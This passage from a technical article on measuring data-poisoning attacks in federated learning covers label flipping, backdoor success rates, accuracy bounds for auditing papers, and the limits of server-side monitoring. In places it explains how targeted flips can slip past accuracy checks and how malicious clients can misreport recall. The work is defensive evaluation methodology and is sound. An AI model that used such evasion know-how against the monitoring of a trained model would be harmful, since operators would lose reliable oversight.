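| Imbalanced, attack | 48% | 27% | 64.3% | 23% |

Under attack, overall accuracy was higher with the imbalanced data (48%) than with the balanced data (43%), but the model recognized the nine smaller classes only half as often. The mean per-class accuracy (macro recall) of 27% reflects this much better than overall accuracy does.

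The attack lowered accuracy on the nine smaller classes by roughly 25 points in both settings. The imbalanced model seemed more robust because class 0, which made up much of the test set, lost 22 points instead of 58. If the test set had the same class mix as the training set, 10/19 of its images were in class 0, and overall accuracy should be 68% without an attack and about 45% under attack. The published 68% matches, but the published 48% under attack doesn't quite fit.

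This attack was untargeted, with no source or target class. The malicious clients altered their updates to push the model away from the direction the honest clients were moving it. The experiment is good evidence that overall accuracy can mislead when classes are unequal, but it does not measure how easily a targeted flip can go unnoticed. Mean per-class accuracy would not be enough for that purpose either, since losing one of ten classes completely lowers it by at most 10 points.

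### Effectiveness, stability and utility cost

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* argues for reporting three properties of an attack together: how effective it is, how stable it is over time, and how much it reduces the model's ordinary performance. For backdoors, the paper measures clean accuracy the same way as ASR, by the mean and spread over the last rounds.

One of the paper's experiments shows why ASR and clean accuracy should be reported together. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, one backdoor reached a high ASR at a poisoning level where clean accuracy collapsed. The attack would look strong in a table that reported only ASR, but an operator would probably notice that the model had stopped working. Other attacks kept a high ASR with little loss of clean accuracy, and the paper describes these as more dangerous.

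The argument is written from the point of view of an attacker, who cares about lost accuracy because it makes the attack visible. It applies equally to someone testing a defence, because lost accuracy is itself a harm.

However, the paper does not apply all three measures to label flipping. It classes label flipping as a Byzantine attack, and for these attacks it uses only the mean and spread of the accuracy loss. An appendix describes random, inverse and targeted versions of the flip and states that the experiments use the targeted one. The paper therefore scores a targeted attack with measures meant for attacks on the whole model.

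In the invented example, this method would show a loss of 5.7 points for the attack on FedAvg but not the rise in ASR from 2% to 64%. The problem is worse for Purchase100 and Texas100, a dataset of hospital records that also has 100 classes. If the classes are equally common, misclassifying every example of one class lowers accuracy by at most 1 point, so a reader could easily conclude that the attack had failed.

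The paper omits its results for individual Byzantine attacks, so readers have no published figure to correct. A tester can avoid the problem by averaging ASR and source recall over the last rounds as well.

### Auditing a paper that reports only accuracy

The first thing to check is how the attack changes the labels. Accuracy may be a suitable measure if the attack changes labels in every class. If it changes labels in only one class, the next step is to calculate how poorly the model could perform on that class and still reach the published accuracy.

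When a paper gives accuracy with and without the attack, the difference divided by π(s) gives a rough estimate of the lost recall. Accuracy under attack also sets a firm minimum for source recall. In the worst case, every error falls on the source class, so

source recall ≥ 1 − (1 − clean accuracy) / π(s)

When the right-hand side is negative, accuracy guarantees nothing. The table shows the guaranteed source recall for equally common classes.

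| Clean accuracy under attack | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

One framework's reported Fashion-MNIST accuracies under label flipping, 90.1% to 92.5%, guarantee only that the recall for any single class is at least 1% at the lowest accuracy and 25% at the highest. The true recall may be far higher, but the accuracies don't show that it is. The quotient in the formula is also an upper limit on ASR, so an accuracy of 99% on ten equal classes means an ASR of at most 10%.

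The formula assumes that the published accuracy comes from one common test set. Some papers measure accuracy on each client's own data and average the results. *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers weight clients by their number of examples, others weight them equally, and very few papers explain which method they use. If one client has 900 test images and an accuracy of 90%, and another has 100 and an accuracy of 50%, weighting by examples gives 86% and equal weighting gives 70%. The survey recommends weighting by examples, because otherwise clients with very little data can dominate the result. This weighting is also easier to audit because it gives the same answer as pooling all the test images.

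Readers can settle the question with a confusion matrix, which is often in an appendix. They should check that the matrix comes from the defended model and that the entries for each true class add up to 100%. If the entries for each predicted class add up to 100% instead, the diagonal shows precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct.

If there is no matrix, a table of precision and recall for each class can still limit the ASR. The target class's precision P(t) and recall R(t) reveal how many images the model wrongly gave the target label, and the mislabelled source images cannot outnumber them:

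ASR ≤ (n(t) / n(s)) · R(t) · (1 / P(t) − 1)

Here n(t) and n(s) are the numbers of test images in the target and source classes. In the three-class matrix from the first section, bird recall is 93% and bird precision is 93/147, or 63.3%. The limit is 0.93 × (1 / 0.633 − 1) = 54%, close to the actual ASR of 52%. The two-point difference comes from ships labelled as birds.

The remaining option is to rerun the code. About 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed had published their code. For federated learning, there is also the benchmark *SoK* (separate from Abad and colleagues' review, which has the same short title), which covers more than 32 attacks and defences. The software for *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* is also public. If the researchers released the final model, the auditor only needs to run it on the test images and count the predictions.

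If not, the auditor has to retrain the model and should first try to reproduce the published accuracy, which can fail. Khan and colleagues, for example, could not reach the accuracy published for a defence called FedRecover on Fashion-MNIST with the stated learning rate, so they used one ten times as high. Once the accuracies agree, the auditor can save every test prediction from the four runs and calculate all the missing numbers from them.

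### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy is the right main measure for untargeted attacks, including all-class flips, where the attacker wants to damage the whole model. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025), a defence that uses a blockchain, reports only accuracy on the ordinary test set for untargeted attacks, but adds a second test set for backdoors to measure the attacker's task.

Even for an untargeted attack, the test set should have roughly equal classes, or the paper should also report mean per-class accuracy. In the imbalanced CIFAR-10 experiment, which used an untargeted attack, overall accuracy didn't show how badly the model did on the smaller classes. Adding the recall of the worst class takes almost no extra work, and would also reveal a defence that had removed the only clients with examples of that class.

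Accuracy alone can also be enough to assess a targeted flip if it is very high and the source class is common. In a two-class task with equal classes, 99% accuracy under attack guarantees a recall of at least 98% for both. With many classes or a rare source class, accuracy alone is hardly ever enough.

### What a deployed server cannot measure

Computing any number in the results table requires the true labels. A researcher has a labelled test set, but the server in a real deployment may not. Khan and colleagues chose three defences that need no data at the server, partly because they consider this more realistic. A server without labelled data can compare updates and exclude clients, but it cannot test whether the resulting model still recognizes airplanes.

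The server could ask each client for one accuracy figure, as *AntiFLipper* does, which would add almost nothing to the data traffic. For the server to estimate source recall, each client would have to send two counts for each class, the number of examples and the number the model labelled correctly. Individual counts would reveal which classes a client holds, though secure aggregation could in principle give the server only the totals.

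Malicious clients can still lie about their results. Suppose each of ten clients has 100 airplane photographs, of which the model recognizes 25. If three malicious clients report that it recognized all of theirs, the server calculates a recall of 475 out of 1,000, or 47.5%, instead of 25%. Honest reports can also be wrong if people have mislabelled their own pictures.

The operator can't do a control run either, because they don't know which clients to leave out. Without a control run, they have no background rate to subtract and can't separate the damage done by the defence from the damage done by the attack. The closest substitute is to run the four tests before deployment, on data as similar as possible to the clients'.

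*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* advises operators to watch for unusual swings and losses in accuracy. This could catch an attack that damages the whole model, but it is less likely to catch a targeted flip, which may reduce accuracy less than ordinary changes in the clients' data do. Monitoring accuracy also requires some labelled examples.

An operator who can collect a few hundred recent images could have people label them. The operator should draw the sample at random or look specifically for airplanes. Checking only images that the model labelled as birds would measure the share of them that are airplanes, which is different from the ASR. In the three-class matrix, 52 of the 147 images labelled as birds were airplanes, or 35%, while the ASR was 52%. If airplanes are rare in the clients' data, their share among the predicted birds could be close to zero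 even when the model labels every airplane as a bird.
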